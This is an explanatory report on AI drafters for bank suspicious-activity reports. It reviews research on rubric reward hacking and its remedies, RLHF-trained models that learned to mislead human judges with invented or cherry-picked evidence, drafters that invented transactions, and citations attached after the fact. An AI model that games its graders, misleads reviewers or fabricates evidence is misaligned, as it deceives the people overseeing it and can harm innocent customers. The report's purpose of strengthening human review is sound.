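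In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned points every time. They trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores and tracked quality with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from other benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

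Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most also did slightly worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria. With only one run per setting, the smaller differences could be chance.

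Dropout also can't add a criterion that was never in the rubric. If the bank hides three of the six narrative elements at random, there are 20 possible checklists. With the strict grader, draft A scores higher than draft B on 16 of them and the same on the other four.

Early stopping takes even fewer resources, but the developer has to know when to stop. The weak grader's score can't show this, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric should shrink as training succeeds. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. In the medical runs with a weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest left the panel's score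 at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the grader's highest score.

These savings are small, and the method works only against grader errors. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so anyone relying on the signal would have continued the medical run until judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

A developer can also search the training record for signs of hacking. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers, and it located the start of hacking in all six runs where hacking occurred. Monitors that checked one step at a time missed three. A bank could similarly compare this month's drafts with those from six months ago, since a phrase that looks normal in one narrative stands out when it appears in all of them.

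The remaining approach is to find and fix flaws in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bad answers that met every criterion. The same model, in separate roles, confirmed the defect and rewrote the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. Training small models on the improved rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

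The researchers describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect because they measured the quality of the final answers, not whether hacking had decreased. Still, unlike the other remedies, this approach targets criteria that nobody thought to include. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

An attacker trying to exploit the six-element checklist would soon produce something like draft A. A new criterion might fix this by requiring the narrative to report the customer's explanation and any documents that support or contradict it. To apply it, the grader would need to read the invoices as well as the narrative, and so repeat part of the investigation.

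## How well people catch errors in AI-written drafts

A human reviewer is usually a bank's main safeguard against an AI drafter's mistakes. In most experiments, people who checked AI output let a large share of its errors through. They did better when they could easily compare each statement with the underlying records.

### An early experiment and its reanalysis

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a model on scores meant to imitate people's ratings. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another wrote short computer programs.

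People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the story questions, 35 people hired online had three minutes to read the model's argument and consult the story. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. People earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Source of the training scores | Wrong outputs that people passed, before training | After training |
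|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | A model trained on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. They learned to invent more convincing evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write tangled programs that passed the students' tests. People used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

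However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in how the researchers had trained the story models. The software cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The grader that produced the training scores never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

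Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave both the model and the grader the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore stopped the model from learning the task, but it may not be the only reason the original model learned to mislead. They did not rerun the other settings or the human study, and they still consider the general risk real.

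A bank would make the same mistake if its reviewers saw the Marlow narrative but not the ledger or the invoices, since they could then reward only plausibility. Reviewers also need enough time to read the records. People in the original study had the story in front of them but only three minutes, and the stories averaged nearly 4,000 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read.

### Reviewers in medicine, public benefits and law

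In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors each checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. They missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Nine in ten doctors still called the drafts trustworthy.

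According to the clinical reference service epocrates, between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. At least another fifth must therefore have been edited but sent with the error still there.

The patients were fictional, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. In live pilots, clinicians used few AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how many errors the clinicians missed.

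Benefits work is closer to a bank's compliance work because staff apply complicated rules to the facts about a client. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. They randomly assigned 31 to work alone and 94 to see suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy they set at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

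Suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered that by about 18 points, while seeing a correct one raised it to 73%. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%.

Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the caseworkers agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots. The caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly when the chatbot was always right. A bank should therefore expect its reviewers to reject some good drafts as well as pass some bad ones.

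Fabricated legal citations are particularly easy to check, because anyone with access to a legal database can look them up. Even so, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings that contained them, and the number has grown every year despite court sanctions. The count doesn't measure how often lawyers miss these errors, because some of the filings came from people representing themselves and nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers caught before filing. It does show that people sometimes fail to check citations even when checking is easy and they risk punishment.

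### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In the clearest experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

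| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A bank could build the same kind of trust by accident. If an AI drafter gets Marlow's dates and totals right every time, reviewers may start trusting its assessment of the flood, which is much harder to get right.

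People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six fictional cases. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose suggestions were error-free. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they scored 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9%. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of the errors, not of "AI exposure", which the newsletter gives as the cause. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced that effect.

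Citing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI answers led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

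The dangerous cases were those where the doctor was right and the system was wrong. When the doctor judged that none of the sources supported the system's answer, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, the doctor did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Deciding on an answer before seeing the system's did not reliably keep doctors from abandoning a right answer.

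A closure note about Marlow could have the same effect. It might cite genuine invoices from the Portuguese exporter, and a reviewer who opened them would find evidence that Marlow ordered tiles. But the invoices can't show that the tiles were worth the price or that anyone shipped them.

### When errors are rare

In the experiments, 22% of the drafts for the primary-care doctors and 30% of the later suggestions for the radiologists contained errors. A good AI drafter would make far fewer. Reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them, so they may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

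Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a rational choice. The chance of finding an error in V minutes of checking is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. A reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including time that others later spend dealing with missed errors, should check for κ × ln(q/q₀) minutes. Here q is the share of drafts with an error and q₀ is the share below which checking is not worth the time. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if the reviewer misses it. This makes q₀ about 0.85%.

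| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | None | 5 |

An AI drafter that makes a tenth as many errors saves the reviewer nearly all the checking time, but just as many errors get through. This happens even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. A real reviewer at a bank might check even less, because the bank may never find out about a missed launderer and the reviewer may never face any consequences.

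A reviewer who merely believes that errors are rare will also check less. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate, but when they put the rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The test covered one language model following explicit instructions about costs, and people may respond less sharply. But a bank that tells its staff a new drafter is "99% accurate" is taking the same risk, especially if that percentage refers to dates and amounts.

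### Twenty drafts a day or sixty

An AI drafter can also weaken review by giving reviewers more to read. If a reviewer's workload rises from 20 drafts to 60 in a seven-hour day, the time for each draft falls from 21 minutes to seven. Under Lijo's formula, the effect of having less time depends on how hard the errors are to find.

| Average time needed to find an error | Caught with 21 minutes per draft | Caught with 7 minutes per draft |
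|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 65% | 30% |

If 5% of drafts contain an error and finding one takes ten minutes on average, a reviewer with 20 drafts a day misses about one error every eight working days. With 60 drafts a day, the reviewer misses three every two days, which is 12 times as many errors for three times as many drafts. The formula assumes steady attention, so it probably underestimates how many errors the reviewer misses with 60 drafts, when fatigue is also likely.

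Some evidence comes from people working without such pressure. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials had no backlog to clear, and in alternating weeks they wrote follow-up questions on old claims with or without AI drafts. All eight considered it important to edit the drafts, and the AI system saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant.

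The state's quality reviewers compared questions the officials wrote without AI help during the trial to the questions originally sent on the same claims. They preferred the trial questions 56% of the time and the original ones 26%. The officials may have written better questions because they had more time, but Magesh and colleagues point out that the eight officials may have been unusually skilled or taken more care because researchers were watching. The trial contained no planted errors, so it cannot show how many the officials would have caught.

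For a bank, the lack of time savings may be the more useful finding. If careful editing takes as long as writing from scratch, a manager who triples reviewers' workloads because AI drafts quickly is giving them less time to review each draft.

### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors are hard to find no matter how long a reviewer spends on the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal uses of AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. It argues that a text gives no sign of what it leaves out, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

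This is slightly too strong for SARs. A reviewer with a list of the documents in Marlow's file can notice that the narrative omits the invoices. But if the investigation missed Marlow's second account, it will not be on the list, and the reviewer would have to search for it.

AI reviewers also struggle with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. The experiment did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything.

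Omissions matter most in closure notes, which can mislead even when every statement in them is true. A reviewer who compared each sentence of such a note with the records would find nothing wrong.

### Reviewers who can trace each statement

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research, includes an unusually encouraging experiment on review. The system's developers planted errors in an AI-written paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four, who also had the system's detailed work records and an AI assistant to search them, found an average of 3.5.

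The experiment is very small, comes from the system's own developers, and cannot separate the benefit of the records from that of the assistant. A related test suggests the records matter a great deal. The developers gave an AI auditor 50 claims from the system's report, half of which they had falsified. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 without them. Objecting to all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

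Well-organised records also help people catch errors. When the developers audited a simpler AI system whose records were scattered across many files, all three auditors missed that its report had left out a warning about a flaw in the testing. The files contained the evidence, but no single record connected it to the report.

For a SAR, a similar tool could open the relevant ledger entries when the reviewer clicks on a sentence. This would probably help more than adding AI-written explanations to the draft. People defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

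The assistant can also be wrong. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors inserted into legal citations, but about six in ten of its objections were mistaken, judging by its F1 score of 55%. A reviewer who has to dismiss that many false alarms may start dismissing valid objections too. In the *DiscoveryAgent* experiment, one reviewer challenged an objection by pointing to a chart, and the assistant withdrew it. A bank would need reviewers with enough time and knowledge to challenge objections in the same way.

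### Signs of rubber-stamp review

Rubber-stamp review is approval without enough checking to catch a serious error. A bank cannot observe a reviewer's attention directly. Its software can log how long the reviewer spends on each draft, what they change and how many drafts they reject, but each of these measures can be misleading.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to count, but because it depends on both the reviewer and the quality of the drafts, it is also the hardest to interpret. The table shows three hypothetical banks, each with 1,000 drafts and reviewers who never reject a good one.

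| Bank | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts caught | Rejection rate | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafter, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Poor drafter, careless reviewer | 180 | 18 | 1.8% | 162 |
| Good drafter, no checking | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 |

The first two banks have the same rejection rate, but the second approves 81 times as many faulty drafts. A bank therefore can't tell from a low rejection rate how well its reviewers catch errors unless it also knows how many drafts are faulty, which it could estimate by planting drafts with known errors. Setting a minimum rejection rate would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

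Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. Nobody can check a 600-word narrative in 20 seconds, so a reviewer who often approves one that quickly is rubber-stamping, even if every draft is correct. A long review is much weaker evidence of careful checking. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people spent as long on the models' output after training as before it, or slightly longer, and still passed more of the errors.

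Edits measure reliance better than asking people how much they trust the machine, and *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, uses them this way. But the doctors in the simulation edited many of the faulty replies without fixing the error, so a bank should count corrections of fact or judgement separately from changes of wording. If a reviewer changes "moved" to "transferred" in every narrative but has not corrected an amount or added a missing document in six months, either the drafts are excellent or the reviewer is checking only the prose. The software's record of which ledger entries and invoices the reviewer opened would help show which is true.

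## What is known about AI drafting tools in use at banks

Banks and software companies have published a lot about how much time AI tools save, but very little about whether the resulting decisions are right. *Co-Investigator AI*, a September 2025 paper by Naik and colleagues, gives the fullest description of a SAR drafter. Its main results are six investigators' ratings of the drafts on a five-point scale.

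### How Co-Investigator AI builds a narrative

Naik and colleagues first gave raw case files to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases that fitted a template. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, they invented conversations and transactions, even when instructed not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts used up the time saved. Naik and colleagues did not publish a count of these inventions, and both models are now very old, so a current model might do much better.

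Their solution was to divide the work among agents, programs that each do one job. A case like Marlow's would go through roughly these steps:

1. Software turns the alert, the transactions and the customer's records into structured summaries.
2. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive details before an outside language model sees them.
3. A classifier estimates which types of crime the case may involve.
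4. A planning agent decides which specialist agents to run. There are seven, covering matters such as unusual payment volumes, risky countries and the wording of customers' messages. Another agent searches the news and sanctions lists.
5. A writing agent combines the findings into a draft, with the real names restored.
6. An automated judge checks the draft, and an investigator edits it.

The system also has a tool that looks for hidden links between accounts. It might find the two other tiling firms that pay Marlow's exporter, so the system does some investigating as well as writing. However, the seven specialist agents all look for signs that something is wrong. Naik and colleagues describe no agent that tests innocent explanations, such as a flood.

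The judge checks facts against the bank's data and compares the draft with the specialists' findings. These checks should catch many of the invented details that spoiled the earlier drafts. But if the specialists missed Marlow's second account, the judge would probably miss it too, because it relies on their findings. The judge also checks that the narrative contains required elements, including references to negative news. If Marlow has never been in the news, that check could push the drafter to include something that only sounds bad.

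### Ratings presented as percentages

The six investigators worked for one global fintech company. Naik and colleagues divided each average rating by five and published the result as a percentage, so the worst possible rating becomes 20%. The last column of the table shows what the percentages would be if the worst rating counted as zero.

| What the investigators rated | Average rating (1 to 5) | Published percentage | Percentage if a rating of 1 counts as zero |
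|---|---|---|---|
| Time savings | 3.06 | 61% | 52% |
| Analysis of financial transactions | 3.50 | 70% | 63% |
| Completeness of the narrative | 3.52 | 70% | 63% |
| Monitoring of account misuse | 4.67 | 93% | 92% |
| Detection of location anomalies | 5.00 | 100% | 100% |

The 61% is an opinion rating converted to a percentage, and the rating was only just above the middle of the scale. The paper contains no timings, yet Naik and colleagues write in their conclusion that the system saves investigators around 61% of their time. A saving of that size would cut a report that takes two hours, about FinCEN's average, to 47 minutes.

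The 100% is an average of ratings, not a detection rate, although Naik and colleagues describe it as "perfect accuracy". To measure a detection rate, they would have needed to test the system on cases with known location anomalies and count how many it flagged. An investigator reading a draft can judge the anomalies it mentions, but can't notice a missing one without already knowing the case. Naik and colleagues also don't report how many ratings went into each average, so the perfect score could come from a handful of drafts.

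The investigators rated only the system's drafts, not their colleagues' narratives, so a completeness score of 3.52 could be better or worse than normal human work. The score does suggest that the drafts needed a fair amount of editing, and Naik and colleagues intended people to edit them.

### Where approval could become a reward

Reviewers' approval can influence an AI drafting tool through training, reuse of approved text, or selection of the versions reviewers like. Co-Investigator AI clearly uses the last two and may use the first.

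The system keeps a memory of approved narratives and reuses them when its judge checks each new draft. If investigators have approved 200 narratives that call quick transfers abroad "layering", a draft about Marlow that uses the word will look consistent, whether or not the word fits the case. The memory would also preserve good habits, such as always reporting the customer's explanation.

Selection happens before release, when developers score drafts against human investigators' narratives. Part of the score comes from exact checks of dates, amounts and names. For the body of the narrative, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rates how close the draft is in meaning to the human version, across seven categories. A draft that cited matching invoices the human investigator had missed could therefore lose points for differing from the human version.

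It is less certain whether the judge's results are used to train the models. Naik and colleagues write that the results inform "adaptive updates to agent models", but they do not explain whether this means changing the models' parameters.

The judge's objections can also affect the draft in progress, since they lead to a review and a revision. If the judge flags a sentence about the flood as unsupported by the data, the drafter could look for the owner's explanation in the branch's notes or delete the sentence. Either would remove the objection, but deleting the sentence would make the narrative worse.

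These conditions make reward hacking possible, but there is no evidence that it has occurred in Co-Investigator AI, and Naik and colleagues did not test for it. The pressure toward it is probably weaker than in the rubric experiments, where models adapted to thousands of scored attempts. The checks against source data also limit how far a draft can depart from that data.

### A system for finding money mules

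A money mule is someone whose bank account receives stolen money and quickly passes it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system for finding mules at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they all work. The system writes short explanations, rather than SARs, for the analysts who review alerts, but unlike Co-Investigator AI, it has results from live use.

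An ordinary machine-learning model first uses 280 features, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out, to score each customer. Another program calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. A language model then turns the ten most influential features into a list of red flags in plain English.

Three analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. By those figures, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month and false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. These results are more informative than ratings of prose because the analysts were judging the customer. But they don't cover the mules that the system missed, and the analysts can investigate only about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases it scores each week.

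The results also don't show whether the explanations helped, because the bank introduced a new detection model as well. An early version showed analysts charts instead of text, but Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of that version's alerts the analysts confirmed. In feedback sessions, analysts said that the text made alerts easier to sort and pointed out red flags they did not usually monitor. The bank could have measured the text's effect on analysts' decisions by hiding it on a random half of the alerts.

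The explanations may even have inflated the 89%, because analysts could read them before deciding whether a customer was a mule. The language model was instructed to give red flags that explained the score, not reasons to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may influence analysts' judgement.

They tested the text separately, but only to choose a language model. For 20 alerts, evaluators scored the explanations without knowing which model had written each one.

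| Average score (1 to 5) | GPT-OSS-120B (chosen) | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausibility of the suspected method | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Readiness for use in a write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Red flags per alert (a count, not a score) | 2.80 | 3.35 | 3.55 |

OCBC sensibly chose the fastest of the three models, which also got fewer facts wrong than Qwen. Qwen listed more red flags, so a bank that cared most about completeness would have picked it. All three models sometimes exaggerated how much a feature had contributed to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten.

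All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show what the models write about innocent customers. This gap matters because a convincing list of red flags does the most harm when the customer has done nothing wrong.

A correct decision is weak evidence that the text supporting it is correct, as one of the two explanations that Zhang and colleagues published shows. The language model wrote that "the entity has been around" for more than 32 years, and suggested that someone might be using established accounts for crime. The 32 years may well be the customer's age, which was the most influential feature in the detection model overall. In the same explanation, the language model also treated a recently opened account as suspicious. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a money mule, so the text would have counted as part of a success whether or not it was correct.

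### What two American banks report

In a typical account of time savings, First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, claims that AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

Nasdaq Verafin, which sells the agents, makes a narrower claim in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. There, the 50% saving applies to sanctions alerts and enhanced due diligence (extra checks on high-risk customers), neither of which involves drafting a SAR. The saving may be real, but it is weak evidence of how well the agents would handle Marlow.

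David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, also says in Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* that documentation is now consistent across every case, which "strengthens our regulatory position". Consistent records are useful, and an examiner would welcome them, but they could still be wrong about a customer. He adds that the agents identify 100% of the cases that need further review, according to the bank's own quality checks. An agent that sent every case for review would also score 100%, so the figure means little without the number of cases sent unnecessarily. It also depends on the bank's checkers recognising every case that needed review.

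Nasdaq Verafin (2026) says more than 650 institutions had adopted its AI agents by June 2026. The company then announced an agent for money-laundering alerts, starting with cash structuring, the type of alert that Marlow's deposits triggered. It also announced an option to let agents close, without human review, alerts they classify as false positives. Each institution can decide how much to automate.

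If a bank chose full automation and the agent wrongly cleared Marlow, nobody would read the agent's reasons before the alert closed. Nasdaq Verafin advertises up to 90% less work on sanctions alerts, but that figure does not measure how many of the cleared alerts deserved attention. However, the agent can use data pooled from Verafin's other customers. If a bank learned that Marlow's owner had made suspicious deposits at another institution, it would have a better basis for its decision as well as a faster way to write it up.

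According to the software company Abrigo, its product gives investigators at F&M Bank, a $3.3 billion bank in Ohio, an AI-written narrative at the start of every alert. Abrigo says this reduces the time they need to gather background information and leaves them more time to evaluate risk. This could help if investigators treat the narrative as a summary of the file. It could also encourage automation bias, since they read the system's account of the customer before forming an opinion.

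### AUSTRAC's warning

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime regulator, has been less enthusiastic. In December 2025, its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports with lots of data but little intelligence value. "The more data you've got, there's a problem of noise," she said. Miller also warned that banks might be filing large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*.

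These remarks were milder than the headline suggests. Miller said banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to assess any use of AI just to produce more reports. The quoted remarks include no count of AI-written reports and no claim that a flood had already arrived.

The stronger claims come from unnamed industry sources, who told reporters that AUSTRAC officials had recently met several banks to urge more careful use of AI, and that one major bank had been reprimanded in a private meeting. If so, the agency was probably unhappy with reports it had already seen. But nobody has published those reports, so the problem could have been invented facts, padding or too many reports.

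AUSTRAC's *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), a guide for businesses that the agency updated the same month, gives a better idea of what it considers a bad report, though it does not mention AI. All five of its bad examples are in capital letters. One is a single sentence claiming that a client's deposits and withdrawals do not fit his age. An AI drafter could fix the capitals and expand the sentence to a page without adding any facts. The result would look much less like a bad report but take longer to read.

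In another bad example, a business received a police enquiry about a customer, found nothing suspicious in the customer's profile, and filed a report anyway. AUSTRAC considers such reports to have very limited intelligence value, and better writing would not increase it.

The good examples contain facts that somebody had to notice or look up. In one, an employee recorded that a customer depositing $9,500 in cash had to look up their own address when asked to confirm it. An AI drafter can include that detail only if the employee wrote it down. In another, a cryptocurrency exchange reported forged identity documents but also said its blockchain analysis suggested a low risk. A drafter that had learned to make every case look strong might have left out the blockchain result.

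Australian banks have a particular reason to want fast drafting because they must report within three business days of forming a suspicion, or within 24 hours if it concerns terrorism financing. US banks normally have 30 days.

AUSTRAC wants more reports from some businesses. In a letter to wealth management businesses, it complained that 98% of them had not filed any reports in 2025. Three businesses had filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's reports. An AI drafting tool would help address AUSTRAC's complaint if it led some of the others to file well-founded reports.

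### More reports, or more time for each case

Jim Richards, formerly of Wells Fargo, expects AI agents to increase the number of reports but not necessarily their quality. In Butler's account, a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens, and banks already file when in doubt. Butler expects reports to surge over two to four years, with other banks quickly following the largest ones.

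The software companies predict that investigators will spend the saved time on deeper analysis. Nasdaq Verafin says FNBO can redirect up to 50% of its capacity this way. That figure may only restate the time saved, since neither the bank nor the company reports what investigators did with the time.

Both outcomes are possible because banks can use the time saved by an AI drafter in different ways. Suppose an investigator works 40 hours a week and spends three hours investigating each case and one hour writing it up. Suppose also that an AI drafter cuts the writing time, including review, to 15 minutes.

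| What the bank does with the saved time | Cases per week | Investigation per case | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on more cases | 12.3 | 3 hours | 40 |
| Investigates each case longer | 10 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 40 |
| Cuts staff costs | 10 | 3 hours | 32.5 |

Only the second choice gives the investigator more time to check the flood story. A manager judged on cost or backlog size will probably prefer one of the others, so Richards's forecast seems more likely for most banks.

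More reports would not always be a bad sign. If a bank had capped its alerts for lack of staff, as U.S. Bank did, faster investigators could let it file many more reports that were worth filing. OCBC's alerts rose by 43% while the share that analysts confirmed went up. But OCBC had replaced its detection model, and a bank that buys only a drafting tool has no reason to expect the same improvement.

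None of these studies, company accounts or official statements compares what investigators did with AI-drafted and human-drafted reports. A fair comparison would start with cases a bank had already decided to report and assign each at random to a person or an AI drafter. The financial intelligence unit could then count how often investigators opened each kind of report, asked the bank for documents or started a case. This would measure only the value of the writing, because launderers whose cases the bank had closed without reporting would be in neither group.

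## Checks that test whether wrongdoing was caught

A bank can't wait for convictions to learn whether its AI drafter misses criminals, but it can run its own checks. A well-written narrative alone isn't enough to pass them. These checks vary widely in what they can find and how thoroughly they have been tested.

| Check | Failures it can find | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Link every claim to a record | Weak cases made to look strong with false details | On AI systems, including one that sorts money-laundering alerts |
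| Change key facts and run the case again | Reports and closures whose stated reasons are not the real ones | On the same alert-sorting system, with synthetic data |
| Show the reviewer the records before the draft | All three, if the evidence is in the file | Borrowed from medicine, with discouraging results |
| Separate the filing decision from the drafting | Weak reports and wrongly closed cases | A proposal |
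| Reinvestigate a random sample | All three | Banks have tested monitoring software in a similar way, but not AI drafters |
| Insert seeded cases | Wrongly closed cases, and weak reports if some seeded customers are innocent | Borrowed from airports; benchmarks test AI investigators in a similar way |

### Linking claims to records

The AI drafter attaches a record to each claim, such as a ledger entry, an invoice or a note of a phone call. Software confirms that the record exists and that the amounts and dates match. A reviewer then opens the record and decides whether it supports the claim. The software's part takes almost no time, but a narrative with 30 claims would take the reviewer half an hour at a minute per claim.

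This works well against invented or garbled details. It could have caught the tenfold exaggerations that Zhang and colleagues found in explanations of money-mule alerts. Software alone will not detect a claim that reverses the meaning of a genuine source. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, describes a report that cited a real judgment as treating a property arrangement as a gift, when the court had rejected that argument from one of the parties. A narrative about Marlow could similarly link to a real note of a branch visit and present the teller's suspicion as the owner's admission.

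A link also doesn't show why the drafter reached its conclusion. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a citation can have one of these properties without the other. Their model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, but moved its citation from an article on Ledger to a summary of a Batman television episode.

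The model switched its citation to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages, even though the original passage was still available. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. All four were small models with 7 billion parameters, so a current drafter may cite more carefully. But it could still decide that Marlow is honest because most tilers are, and attach the invoices afterwards.

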